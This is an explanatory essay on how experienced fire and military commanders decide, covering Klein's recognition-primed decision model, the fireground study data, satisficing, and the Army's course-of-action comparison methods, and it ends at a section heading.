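# How experienced commanders choose: recognition-primed decisions and options suggested by machines

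## What a command decision is and how it was long expected to be made

Recognition-primed decision making is a psychological account of how experienced people choose what to do when time is short. According to this account, a fire officer or battle commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, thinks of the action that usually goes with it, imagines carrying it out, and gives the order if the imagined version works, seldom comparing one plan with another. The American psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues proposed the account after interviewing fireground commanders in 1985. These are the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. The US Army paid for the interviews, although for years it had backed a quite different idea of how commanders should choose, and that idea still has serious defenders.

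### Decisions, decision points and courses of action

*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) opens with a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander sees no smoke or flames from the front, so he walks round to the side. Through a basement window he sees that the laundry chute is alight and the fire is spreading to the basement ceiling. He sends crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above, but they report that it has already passed the second floor. Back at the front, he sees smoke pouring from the eaves and works out that the fire has gone up the chute to the fourth floor and along the corridor to the front. He calls for another unit and tells his crew to stop fighting the fire and search room by room for people. Everyone gets out, but the fire guts the building.

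That officer could have acted differently at several moments. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, appear to describe the same fire, and they list what he could have done when he found the burning chute: continue inspecting the building, attack the fire in the basement, attack it from a higher floor or begin an evacuation. They call such a moment a decision point, meaning a time when more than one action was possible, whether or not the commander noticed a choice.

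The last part of that definition affects what counts as a decision. In *Strategies of Decision Making*, Klein (1989) describes a commander who, on hearing that the researchers were studying decisions, replied that he never made any. He meant that he never built two options and then struggled to pick the better one. The fireground interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative themselves, or ask what a novice might have been foolish enough to try, to establish that one existed. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Klein (2008) likewise says that people make a decision when they commit themselves to one action where plausible alternatives exist, even if they never identify those alternatives. Someone who reserves the word for a conscious choice between two plans will count far fewer decisions, so any figure for how often commanders compare options depends on who is counting and how.

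In military usage, a course of action is one possible plan for dealing with a situation. Klein's 1989 article gives an example from an exercise in which an Army brigade's staff had to delay an enemy advance. The operations officer's first idea was to crater a road at a choke point in a wood, mine the ground on either side, and direct artillery at the enemy as they halted or slowed to get around the obstacles. That plan is one course of action, and doing much the same in open country, where observers could call in the artillery, is another.

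### The standard model of choice

Before 1985 most decision researchers, and the armies that took advice from them, assumed that a good decision has a definite form. The decision maker lists the options, names the criteria that matter, gives each criterion a weight, scores every option on every criterion, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. The technical name is multiattribute utility analysis. If *s*₁(*a*), *s*₂(*a*) and so on are the scores of an action *a* on each criterion, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights, the value of the action is

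*V*(*a*) = *w*₁*s*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ(*a*)

and the rule is to choose the *a* for which *V* is largest. Here is the apartment fire in that form, with invented scores out of ten and weights that add up to one.

| Option | Occupants' lives (0.5) | Crew safety (0.3) | Saving the building (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoses to the upper floors | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Search and evacuate | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6.1 |
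| Protect the neighbouring buildings | 2 | 8 | 3 | 4.0 |

Searching has the higher score. If the occupants had already left, the commander might cut the weight on their lives to 0.1 and raise the weight on the building to 0.6. The hoses would then score 6.8 and the search 3.3. Much of the method's appeal is that everything behind the choice is written down, so a superior can dispute it and an instructor can teach it.

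A related method, decision analysis, deals with uncertain outcomes. The decision maker draws a branching tree of what might follow each action, estimates each branch's probability and value, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. Both methods were used in training courses and computer aids, and by Klein's reading, the Army's 1984 staff manual prescribed the steps of the first method.

This method is hard to use because it requires so many judgements. When Klein and colleagues recast the apartment fire in this way, they named six possible actions and five criteria, which means thirty scores and five weights. The commander has to settle all of these before doing any arithmetic, and they are all out of date once smoke appears at the eaves. The scheme also treats calling for help and ordering the search as alternatives, although the real commander did both together.

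### Satisficing, and the question Simon left open

Doubts about this picture of choice are much older than the fireground interviews. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described the classical theory's requirements in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Under the classical theory, a person must attach a definite value to every possible outcome and rank all outcomes consistently. In the usual versions, the person must also know either the exact result of each action or the probability of each possible result. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could, when facing choices of any complexity. He had no experiments of his own to show what they do instead, and acknowledged that he was drawing on common experience.

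His alternative starts by classing each outcome as either satisfactory or not. The person then takes the first satisfactory option without searching for the best, which Simon soon named "satisficing." His example is a man selling a house who has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price. The man would do better with $25,000 than $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In that case he has no set of offers to compare. If satisfactory options are easy to find, the person's standard rises, and if they are hard to find, it falls or the search widens.

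Looking for a good option instead of the best one can greatly shorten the search. Simon tried a version of this procedure on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he found that he needed to examine fewer than a hundred.

Simon himself pointed to a gap in this account. The house seller does not have to think of offers, because the buyers bring them in a definite order. A chess player, however, has to come up with the moves, and Simon conceded that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined." That order matters greatly to a commander. If ideas came to mind at random, an officer might have to reject a dozen bad ones before reaching one that would work, and the search would use up the time saved by not comparing options. Klein and colleagues asked how people can be sure of finding a workable option without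 generating and evaluating every possible one.

### Why the Army paid for a different approach

In the early 1980s the Army was still investing in the standard model. Adelman, Donnell and colleagues, who wrote *Issues in the Design and Evaluation of Decision-Analytic Aids* (1984), were working on computer aids of this type for the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences (ARI), which studies how soldiers think, train and work. A year later ARI began a research programme on planning, problem solving and decision making to make decision research more useful to people in the field.

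Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, writes that attempts to apply traditional decision research, in training or in decision aids, "had proven very disappointing", and that ARI concluded more of the same would not meet the Army's needs. According to his 1989 article, officers disliked the aids because they took too long, reduced the situation to letters and numbers, and left the user to estimate probabilities, enter utilities and rate options out of context. The aids also made no use of an experienced officer's skill at sizing up a situation, noticing what does not fit, and improving a plan that almost works.

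The complaint about time had a little experimental support. When Klein and colleagues planned the fireground work, they found only three relevant studies. In two, people trained in analytic methods did better when they had enough time, but the researchers found no such benefit when time was restricted. In the third, time pressure made it harder for people to apply even their own decision rules. None of the three studies involved commanders.

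The story of the failed aids deserves some caution because it comes largely from Klein, whose company won the contract for the new approach. In his 1989 article, he says the aids went unused but doesn't say how many the Army built or how many officers tried them. ARI's own foreword to the fireground report doesn't mention any failure. It presents the research as an alternative to the model that most decision theory courses teach. According to the foreword, ARI was looking for ways to draw knowledge and decision models out of experts so that designers could base future decision aids on them. Machines were therefore part of the study's purpose from the start, although its subjects were firefighters.

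Firefighters suited the purpose because their commanders allocate people and equipment, as officers in battle do. These commanders also have long experience and often only seconds to make decisions on which lives depend. Most laboratory experiments had none of these conditions and instead gave novices an unfamiliar problem, clear information and nothing to lose.

The research that grew from this programme and from similar work elsewhere was called naturalistic decision making. It is the study of how experienced people make decisions in their real work, under time pressure and uncertainty and with high stakes. For example, a researcher might interview an officer about last month's factory fire rather than ask students to choose between two lotteries. ARI paid for the field's first conference, in Dayton, Ohio, in 1989. The Navy had also become interested after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook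 an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down in 1988.

Naturalistic researchers mostly study tasks with no agreed right answer, so, as Klein's 1997 report acknowledges, they use the experts' own strategies as the standard. This is reasonable for describing how experts work, but it cannot show that the experts chose well or that they would not have done better by comparing options.

### Reading the situation, and two kinds of aid

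The standard model begins once the options have been identified. Naturalistic researchers look more closely at the earlier stage, which they call situation assessment. This is the commander's understanding of what is happening, what matters and what will happen next. (The fireground report uses the term "situational awareness".) In the apartment building, the officer thought he could contain the fire from the second floor until he saw smoke at the eaves. He then realized that the fire was about to trap people on the fourth floor, which left him little to decide.

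A designer can therefore try to help such an officer with either of two kinds of aid. An option-giving aid proposes one or more actions, such as by displaying "evacuate now" or ranking three plans. A situation-showing aid organises information, such as by marking on a floor plan where the heat is rising and where each crew is, and leaves the choice of action to the user. Klein and colleagues hypothesised that under time pressure officers would ignore option-giving aids or perform worse with them, and that situation-showing aids would help. They had not tested either kind.

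An aid can also do harm when people trust it too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, more than the evidence warrants. For example, a commander might leave a crew on a roof that they report feels soft underfoot because the heat display shows no warning, even though the crew's report is the better sign of danger.

The main objection to the decision aids of the 1980s was the work they required, since the officer had to supply weights and probabilities while the fire grew. That objection does not apply to a machine that shows a finished plan within seconds. Simon had left open where the first option comes from, and it no longer has to come from the commander's experience, because such a machine can suggest one before the commander has thought of any.

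The remaining questions are how experienced commanders choose, whether their method is good enough to rely on, and what changes in the choice and in the commander when a machine offers an option first.

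## The recognition view: the 1985 fireground study and the model built from it

Klein and colleagues expected officers who were short of time to narrow their options to two and compare them. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but it turned out, in their words, "to be too conservative". The officers generally had one option in mind at a time, and many did not feel they had made a decision at all.

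### Twenty-six officers and thirty-two incidents

Seven of the ten fire departments the researchers approached agreed to take part. The researchers interviewed 26 officers (16 chiefs, four captains and six lieutenants), who had at least 12 years' service and averaged 23. A typical interview lasted two hours and covered one incident that had tested the officer's command or departed from routine. The 32 incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. One huge fire at an oil pumping station counts as three incidents, and two others are accounts of the same fire by officers of different rank.

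The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline of what had happened and what the officer could see or knew at each moment. For each command, they asked what he wanted to achieve, what else he had considered, how he had settled on the action, how long that took and where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. They pressed first for signs of calculation, rules or deliberation, and looked for another explanation only when the officer could not supply these. Any bias from that order should have favoured the standard model.

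The effect of the choice of incidents is harder to judge. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain that experts do routine work automatically and can say little about it, but are novices when a problem is wholly new. The interviewers therefore looked for unusual incidents that officers had handled well because of their experience. Incidents picked this way are likely to show experience at work. Klein and colleagues argue for an opposite effect, that hard cases should involve more deliberation than everyday ones, so their figures, if anything, overstate deliberation. Both effects are plausible, and the study does not show which is larger.

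A decision point could count even if the officer hadn't noticed a choice, so the researchers often had to question officers closely to find the alternative. At one house fire, an officer sent a crew inside with a hose to attack the fire at its source. This looked like routine procedure, but when the interviewers pressed him, they learned that he could also have sent the hose round the back, broken some windows and sprayed water in from there, perhaps sooner. He had never considered it, because water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house. He added that people who should know better did it too often, to spare their crews the risk of going inside. The researchers counted this as one of their 156 decision points, about five per incident.

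### The counts

The researchers then sorted the decision points by how the officer had arrived at the action.

| How the officer arrived at the action | Decision points | Of these, at the pumping station | Under 1 min | 1–2 min | 2–5 min | Over 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a prototype | 127 | 10 | 114 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Deliberated between options | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
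| Constructed a new option | 11 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Received options from outside and selected one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 156 | 22 | 122 | 15 | 10 | 9 |

A prototype here is an officer's general picture of a kind of incident, such as a house fire, built from so many examples that the individual cases have merged. The researchers found only three instances of officers reasoning from a particular past fire, all included in the 127, although they had expected such reasoning and asked about it repeatedly. In one, an officer at a burning apartment building noticed a billboard near the roof, remembered another that had fallen into the street, and had the crowd moved back.

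The researchers also had a category for decisions made by fixed rule, but they placed no decisions in it. Rules such as "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" were easy to state, but a novice could not have applied them safely, because the skill lies in knowing that the roof is about to collapse. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), from ShadowBox Training, a company that trains people in decision skills, includes a similar anecdote about a fire chief who told Klein that he simply followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that it was not written down.

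When officers did deliberate, they usually did something much simpler than the standard model's weighted scoring. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could send the man up the remaining side rails or wait for a hand ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. Another, worried that leaking gas would set fire to nearby houses, considered whether to break into an empty one or look for somebody with a key. He decided against breaking in because he did not want the public to think of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". In cases like these, the officer compared only about two options and chose between them on a single consideration.

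Klein and colleagues' figures show that officers made these small comparisons in under a minute at five decision points, yet the researchers argue that weighing options side by side is probably impossible when time is very short. Their argument holds for scoring every option on every criterion, but it does not show that a commander lacks the time to compare two actions on the most important point.

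The figures are not quite consistent. The table has 18 deliberated decisions, but the researchers say in their discussion that officers compared options in only 16 cases, and they don't explain the difference. They also describe roughly 59 per cent of the pumping-station decisions as deliberated, but the table has eight out of 22. These discrepancies don't threaten the main result, since on either count officers compared options at only 10 to 12 per cent of the decision points, against 81 per cent for recognition.

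The decision times need more careful interpretation. When an officer said he had acted "immediately", the researchers recorded less than a minute. They acknowledge that their estimates leave out the time he spent working out what was going on, which was often the most important part of the decision. A commander who studied a building for four minutes and then gave an order at once would be recorded as deciding in less than a minute.

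Later accounts tend to present the finding as more clear-cut than it was. Klein wrote in his 1997 report to the Army that the commanders said they were "not making any comparisons at all". A primer from ShadowBox Training, Klein's own company, leaves out the pumping station because the firefighters there lacked the relevant experience, and so counts 117 recognised decisions out of 134, or 87 per cent. That figure is fair for experts at familiar kinds of incident. But the primer also attributes most of the unrecognised decisions to the pumping station, while the original table lists only 12 of the 29 there. Experienced officers made the other 17 at kinds of incident they knew.

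The row of zeros means that no officer was given a set of options by someone else and picked from it. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about what commanders do with options they did not think of, including those suggested by machines. The closest case was a car rescue in which other firefighters were shouting for one method and the officer in charge stopped to imagine another.

### From recognition to action

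The researchers used these interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model, which explains the order in which options come to mind for experienced people. Simon had no theory of this order. In the model, recognising a situation includes knowing what people usually do about it, so the typical action comes to mind first. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, on Gary Klein's website, the most critical claim in the model is that, thanks to experience, a person's very first idea can already be a plausible one.

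Recognising a situation gives the commander four things at once: realistic goals, cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next, and a typical action. For example, at a fire in a plastics factory, the officer saw smoke coming from the front of the building and took it for a simple fire. His goal was to put it out there, and the typical action was to aim the hoses at the source of the smoke. The cue to watch was the smoke's colour, which he expected to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the seat of the fire.

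No white smoke appeared, so he decided that the seat of the fire must be deeper in the building. He sent a crew onto the roof to let the heat out, and they told him that it felt spongy towards the back. Any roof can feel spongy to people who haven't walked on many, so he went up to test it himself. He judged that the roof was giving way, with the fire probably right underneath, and ordered everyone off.

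If there is time, the commander checks the typical action by mental simulation, imagining it carried out in this particular place to see where it would go wrong. At the car rescue, an acting lieutenant found an unconscious driver in a car that had rolled over. The doors had jammed, and firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic tool that prises metal apart, which was standard procedure. But the roof was almost severed, and he had once heard colleagues describe lifting a victim out through the top. He spent a few seconds picturing the angle of the lift, how to support the man's back and how to turn him. He ran through it at least once more, found no problem and gave the order. His crew cut the roof free and got the driver out, though not quite as he had pictured, because the man's legs were wedged under the dashboard and other firefighters had to free his knees first.

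After imagining an action, the commander can accept it, as in this case, repair it, or reject it and turn to the next most typical. Klein and colleagues suggest that a prototype carries an "action queue", an ordered list with the standard response first and a backup behind it. Their 1993 book describes a rejection during a forest fire. The staff planned to move crews along one road until one of them pointed out that a slight change of wind would bring the fire across it. They closed the road and used a less convenient one, without listing the merits of the two.

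This procedure has a practical advantage over the standard model, in which a commander has no answer until all the options are scored. A commander who evaluates options one at a time always has an action under consideration, and can order it if the fire suddenly requires an immediate decision.

### Three variants

Klein and his colleagues revised the model several times. In 1988 Klein and MacGregor had three versions that differed only in how thoroughly the commander checks an action. The commander carries it out automatically, verifies it first, or works through several actions in turn. By 1997 one of Klein's three variants was for situations that are themselves unclear.

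In a **simple match**, the commander recognises the situation and acts without a conscious check. An officer at a burning factory was still walking round the building when he saw fire coming through a wall. He had his crew turn their hoses on it without first finishing his inspection. Klein thinks this is probably the most common variant.

**Diagnosing the situation.** The commander is unsure what is happening, either from the start or because an expectancy has failed. One way to find out is to build a story that accounts for the evidence and, if there are rival stories, judge which is more plausible. This brings comparison back into the model, but the commander is comparing explanations rather than actions.

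**Evaluating the action.** When the situation is clear but the typical action might not work, the commander mentally simulates that action, as the acting lieutenant did at the car rescue.

Building a story to explain events can go badly wrong. In their 1993 book, Klein and colleagues discuss an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about an off-course Libyan airliner. It had seemed about to land and then fled west. The general tried to imagine why an honest pilot would do that, could not, and took this failure as evidence that the flight was not legitimate. He had the plane forced down. It was a civilian flight that had lost its way, and most of the people on board died. Klein and colleagues argue that even with hindsight it is hard to name a better strategy. That may be so, but the strategy depended on the general being able to imagine the innocent explanation.

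### The house fire and the overpass

The best-known case in the study involves a failed expectancy. A captain led his crew into a two-and-a-half-storey house that had smoke but no flames showing. They broke down the front door, laid a hose through the living room and saw flames shooting up now and then in the room beyond. The captain told them to hit the flames. After a while he sent the man on the nozzle outside for a break and took over the hose.

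The water was making no difference. The room was far too hot. It was also strangely quiet, which the commander noticed because he usually left the ear flaps of his mask open. "If you cool something down, it becomes cool and this didn't," he told the interviewers. "The quietness got me." He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out.

In the short version in the body of the study, the floor falls within a minute of the crew's escape, but in the detailed account in the appendix, the captain was still inside. His men didn't know that he had sent the nozzleman out, and they shouted that the man was missing. The captain then believed it too, stayed behind, and ran to a window to ask about him. At that moment the floor collapsed in the next room, through which his crew had just left, and he jumped out the window. The fire had been in the basement. The floor had muffled its sound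 while letting the heat through, and his water had never reached it.

He put his decision down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues say instead that he noticed a mismatch. In the kind of fire he thought he was fighting, that much heat should have come with loud noise, and water should have cooled the fire. The captain never reached a new diagnosis and did not need one, since getting out was sensible under almost any explanation. The researchers found three decision points of this sort and classed them with the rest as "matched to a prototype", although in these cases the officer acted because nothing matched.

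The overpass rescue shows one-at-a-time evaluation from start to finish, and how it can fail. One winter night a lieutenant's rescue squad answered a call about a woman threatening to jump from a highway overpass. They found her semi-conscious, face down across a three-inch metal bar that held up a road sign above the traffic. Two of his men climbed out without safety ropes and took hold of her arms and legs just before she began to slide. The lieutenant ordered a ladder truck onto the road below to stop the traffic and raise its ladder. He then had to decide how to secure her.

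The standard answer was a Kingsley harness, which snaps on quickly from the front. He imagined his men turning her over to attach it and saw that they might all fall. He imagined attaching it from behind and thought it would strain her back, which tests the next day confirmed. So he rejected the harness and considered a Howd strap, another standard piece of rescue gear. It also goes on from the front, and he rejected it for the same reasons. He could not think of another way to use the strap that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It has a single buckle and fastens easily from behind, and a rope could tie it to the men above her. He called for the belt less than a minute after he arrived.

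Klein and MacGregor use the case to illustrate the serial version of the model, and their summary ends when the lieutenant acts on his choice. The original study describes what happened next. Once the belt was on her, the lieutenant tried to rig a Howd strap round her upper body so that his men could lift her, but they could not follow his directions. She began to slip off the bar. The ladder crew below said they were ready, and he decided to let her down to them on the belt. But ladder belts are made to fit a firefighter in a thick protective coat, and even at its tightest this one was too big for a slender woman in a light jacket. She slid through it and fell, but luckily the ladder crew caught her.

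Tying the rope round her wrists would have been better. The lieutenant thought of this only afterwards, because firefighters no longer regarded rope as a main rescue tool.

He would not have done better by comparing his options, because all four were defective. A scoring table of the harness, the two uses of the strap and the belt would have left out the rope. He needed a fifth option, or a mental simulation detailed enough to include the size of the belt. His experience determined the order in which he considered the options, but it also kept him from considering the rope, the simplest tool. A colleague who asked "why not just tie her on?" would have helped him more than comparing the four options.

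### How the model differs from other short cuts

Psychologists had already proposed several rules for choosing without the full calculation, and Klein and colleagues explain why three of them do not fit what the officers described. The invented scores for the apartment fire make the differences between these rules easier to see. Searching for people scored 9 for occupants' lives, 4 for crew safety and 2 for saving the building. On the same measures, taking hoses to the upper floors scored 5, 5 and 8, and protecting the neighbouring buildings scored 2, 8 and 3.

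Under a lexicographic rule, the commander picks the option that is best on the most important criterion and goes on to the next criterion only to break a tie. If saving lives comes first, the commander chooses the search. The rule is quick, but the commander still needs to have all the options in mind.

In elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the commander sets a cut-off for each criterion. The commander rejects every option that falls below the first cut-off, then every remaining option that falls below the second, and stops when one is left. A cut-off of 6 for lives eliminates the hose and neighbouring-buildings options, leaving only the search. The commander then stops without checking whether the search's 4 for crew safety is tolerable. The commander also cannot add a new option partway through without starting again.

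The rule of conjunctive standards is the closest of the three. Under this rule, the commander does take one option at a time, checks it against a minimum on each criterion, and rejects it if it fails any. If the minimum for crew safety is 5, the search fails and the commander considers the hoses next.

The officers in the study judged whether the situation fitted the prototype, and when they had doubts they pictured the action taking place, rather than going down a list of minimums like this. Picturing the action shows a commander what is wrong with it and perhaps how to fix it, whereas a score of 4 only marks it as a failure. A commander who imagines the search may realise that everyone will have to come down the front stairway, and can send a crew to keep it clear, as the officer at the apartment fire did. The search is then safer than the one in the table. None of the three rules allows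 for improving an option or explains why the first one to come up should be any good.

The researchers found a better precedent in chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had described grandmasters who picked a favourite move and explored it more and more deeply, whereas a computer program of the time looked briefly at every move.

### The pumping-station fire

At Christmas 1983 a storage tank ruptured at a rural pumping station that sent oil and gas to the Midwest. The burning oil made a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The wind chill was 40 degrees below zero Fahrenheit, power lines were down, there were no hydrants, and foam, the only thing that puts out burning oil, was scarce. Fire companies from six small towns arrived with no single commander, and their ski masks made it hard to tell who was in charge.

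None of the officers had seen anything like it. The local captain who arrived first did recognise parts of the problem. Oil was creeping along a ditch towards a chemical plant, so he had a truckload of salt and gravel brought up and blocked the ditch within the hour. But the officers had no prototype for the main fire, and their behaviour in dealing with it came closer to the standard model than anywhere else in the study. They held conferences, listed their options and argued over the advantages and drawbacks.

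Most of the argument was about tank 91, which held 96,000 barrels and was burning round its rim. The commanders could send men up its ladder with a hose, as crews had done at earlier rim fires, but the tank might burst. They could drive a ladder truck up close, but the ground was rough and they might lose a $400,000 vehicle. They settled on spraying foam from the highway. The wind broke the foam up, and when another tank began to boil they pulled back. The next day they had steel pipes made to hook over the rim and deliver foam from above, but the fire burned the foam away. Foams from different suppliers were also incompatible. An oil company's own experts climbed the tank after all, but failed when their truck froze. The officer in command said "our heads were like stone" during those days.

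Then two men arrived from a specialist firm. They looked over the site and knew at once what to do, what equipment to order and where to get it. The fire still took seven days to contain.

Klein and colleagues conclude that the fire left experienced chiefs in the position of novices, who had to work out analytically what an expert would have seen. Comparing options did not help, because it requires some idea of how each will turn out, which the chiefs lacked. This reading is persuasive, but it rests on one fire, which differed in other ways too. The officers had hours instead of seconds, were short of water and foam, and decided in groups. The researchers suspect that some of the deliberation came from the officers' need to agree with one another. Even at this fire, Klein's team classed ten of the 22 decision points as recognition.

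### The limits the researchers set

The whole study depends on what officers remembered. Nineteen of the 32 incidents were less than a year old, but four were more than five years old, and the house basement fire was ten years old. Memories of dramatic events can be wrong, and the two officers who described the pumping-station fire differ on whether it broke out on Christmas Eve or Christmas night. The researchers went out on a few calls to watch commanders at work, but serious fires were too rare to justify waiting for them.

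Much of the rest is inference. The researchers often supplied the alternatives that made a moment count as a decision, and they estimated time pressure largely from the timelines. Coding each incident took three to seven hours, so they did not have two people code the same incidents independently and measure their agreement. Instead, a colleague read and criticised each analysis, and the two lead investigators then went over it again. This would catch slips, but it doesn't show how often an outsider would have categorised the decisions the same way. That is a weakness because, as they admit, the line between following a rule and matching a prototype was blurred.

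Officers may also compare options without being aware of it. In their 1993 book, Klein and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but reply that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks it happens. Their reply has some support, since the officers firmly denied comparing options even when interviewers pushed them to say they had. But a denial is evidence only of what an officer noticed, and how much such interviews can establish is still disputed.

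The researchers built their model from these interviews, so the same interviews could not also test it. They offered their data as a source of hypotheses, not as "firm evidence supporting our model". In its foreword to the study, the Army institute claimed much more, stating that the researchers had tested their model on firefighters and validated the basic approach.

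## The case for comparing options before choosing

Most of the officers in the fireground study decided within a minute and largely alone. A division staff planning an attack two days away has hours or days to decide and many specialists to consult, but often none of them has fought that enemy on that ground. Armies wrote their planning procedures for such staffs, and the argument for comparing several plans is strongest for them.

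### What a comparison can catch

The lieutenant at the overpass might have thought of a rope if he had had more time and a rule that he must find one option of a quite different kind. US Army planners work under such a rule. Each plan must be suitable, feasible, acceptable, complete and distinguishable, which means different in substance from the others. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the Army's planning process, advises staffs to think of more than one way to counter each danger before they draft any plan. In his example, a unit could shell enemy air defences or use a deception to draw their attention elsewhere, and each idea can grow into a separate plan. A commander who chooses shelling because it is the first workable idea will not find out what the deception offered.

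Comparing options also exposes assumptions. Suppose the operations officer wants to attack along a road and somebody else proposes a forest track. The staff now has to say why the road is better, and their reason may be that everyone believes the track is too soft for trucks. A scout can check that belief. If the road had been the only plan, nobody would have had a reason to mention the track.

A shared procedure has uses beyond the choice itself. Peter Thunholm, a Swedish army officer and psychologist, describes planning methods in his conference paper *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (2000) as checklists that preserve what earlier officers learned to consider. They are also a common routine, so any trained officer can join a staff and start work. Thunholm cites a count of the specialities in a German division, which rose from about 40 in 1939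 to about 900 in the mid-1980s. No commander has experience of them all. If the staff writes down several plans, the engineers, gunners and supply officers can each look for the faults they are trained to see. A reviewer can also use the written comparison afterwards to tell whether a bad choice came from a wrong fact or a wrong priority.

Thunholm's doubts about planning by recognition carry some weight because he favours it. In his slides on decisions under time pressure, *Beslutsprocesser i tidskritiska tillämpningar* (Thunholm, 2001), he notes that military commanders get few chances to learn to recognise real battles. He adds that the method does nothing to counter groupthink or fixation on the usual way of using a tool, does not encourage originality, and is based on treating what experts do as what they ought to do.

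### The Military Decision-Making Process

The US Army's procedure is the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP), which has seven steps and is set out in the Army manual *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). According to *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a 2026 Army paper on large-scale combat, the MDMP is still the primary planning process for division staffs, although they struggle to fill their planning cells.

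When the staff receives a mission, it gathers maps and orders and works out how much time it has. In mission analysis, it determines what the higher headquarters wants, which tasks that implies, what the enemy could do, what forces are available, and what restrictions apply. In the 1990s this step alone had 17 parts.

The third step is course-of-action development. The staff drafts several plans, typically three, and drops any that fails one of the five tests. A plan that needs more trucks than the unit can get, for example, is not feasible. The plans are coarse at this stage. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) describes them as covering such things as the type of operation and when it will happen.

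In course-of-action analysis, the staff war-games each remaining plan. The operations officer moves the brigade, another officer responds as the enemy, and the operations officer then responds to that. If the lead battalion crosses a stream, the enemy player may shell the crossing, and the operations officer must find another crossing or a way to hide this one. The staff records the change and notes when the commander would have to make a decision. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, the Army's reference guide for staffs, includes three ways of dividing the ground. In the belt method, the staff works through strips that run across the whole front. In the avenue-in-depth method, it follows one line of advance from start to finish, and in the box method it concentrates on one critical place, such as the crossing.

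The staff war-games each plan separately, so the work resembles a fireground commander's mental simulation, with an opponent added and more people looking for mistakes. The staff doesn't compare the plans with one another until the fifth step, course-of-action comparison. The commander then approves a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work, and the staff writes the order.

### A decision matrix

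Staffs often compare plans in a decision matrix, which uses the standard model's weighted scoring with ranks instead of scores. The best plan on each criterion gets a 1, so the lowest total wins. In this invented example, a brigade has to capture a bridge.

| Plan | Speed | Own losses | Ease of supply | Total with weights 3, 1, 1 | Total with weights 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack along the road | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
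| Approach through the forest | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Cross upstream by boat | 3 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 13 |

The road scores higher in the matrix if speed counts three times as much as losses, and the forest scores higher if the two count equally, even though the ground and the enemy are the same in both cases. A critic could say that the staff can adjust the weights until the option they prefer wins. A defender could reply that the matrix shows what the choice depends on, and that the commander should decide how many casualties to accept to save an hour.

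A less obvious problem is that including the boat plan changes which of the other two plans wins. The boat plan does worse than the forest on every criterion, so no weights could make it win. But if the staff deletes it, the road moves up from third to second on losses. With weights of 2, 2 and 1, the road then scores 7 and the forest 8, so the road wins.

A rank does not show how far apart two plans are, and it can change when the staff adds a weak plan to the list. Brender suggests that a staff may prefer to show measured quantities, such as sixty minutes without enemy fire under one plan and thirty under another, which stay the same when a weak plan is added. The staff still has to put minutes, casualties and fuel on a common scale before adding them up.

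Planners can easily get even the weighting wrong. Because a lower number is better when ranking options, they may also give the most important criterion the lowest weight, which makes it count least. In 2016 the U.S. Army had to correct errors in the weighting instructions in its *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), which then covered the process.

### Favourites and throwaways

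Recognition researchers object that many of these comparisons are not real. They say the staff knows which plan the commander wants, develops it, and adds two poor ones because the procedure calls for three. John Schmitt, a former Marine Corps captain, and Klein call this "a charade of choice" in *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999). They had drawn on studies of Army, Navy and Marine command posts since 1995. They write that staffs often add poor plans this way, but give no count.

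Brender defends the procedure but describes the same habit, in which staffs produce the plan they have been told to produce "with two throwaways". The habit probably exists, since both an advocate and a critic report it, but neither measured how common it is.

The closest measurement comes from Sweden, where Thunholm studied when officers decided on a plan. Only 2 to 9 per cent said they had decided at the point the method prescribed, and between 15 and 50 per cent had already decided while they were reviewing the facts of the situation. An officer who has already decided has little reason to work hard on the alternatives. But these figures do not show that the alternatives were bad, or that the officers would have kept to their choice if a war game had gone against it.

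Brender recommends developing all three plans properly instead of including throwaways. A rejected plan can then serve as a branch plan if circumstances change, or as a deception plan, which the enemy may believe because it could have worked.

Developing good alternatives takes time, however. *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (Rolls, 2020) describes an American armoured brigade in the 1991 Gulf War that received orders at 7.30 for an attack at 9.30. In those two hours its mission, boundaries and final objective changed five times. If the staff had carefully developed three plans, the plans would have been out of date almost as soon as they were finished. Rolls, a Canadian major, wants his army to adopt recognition-based planning, and his examples are fast decisions that succeeded, so they don't show how often fast decisions fail.

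### The Recognitional Planning Model

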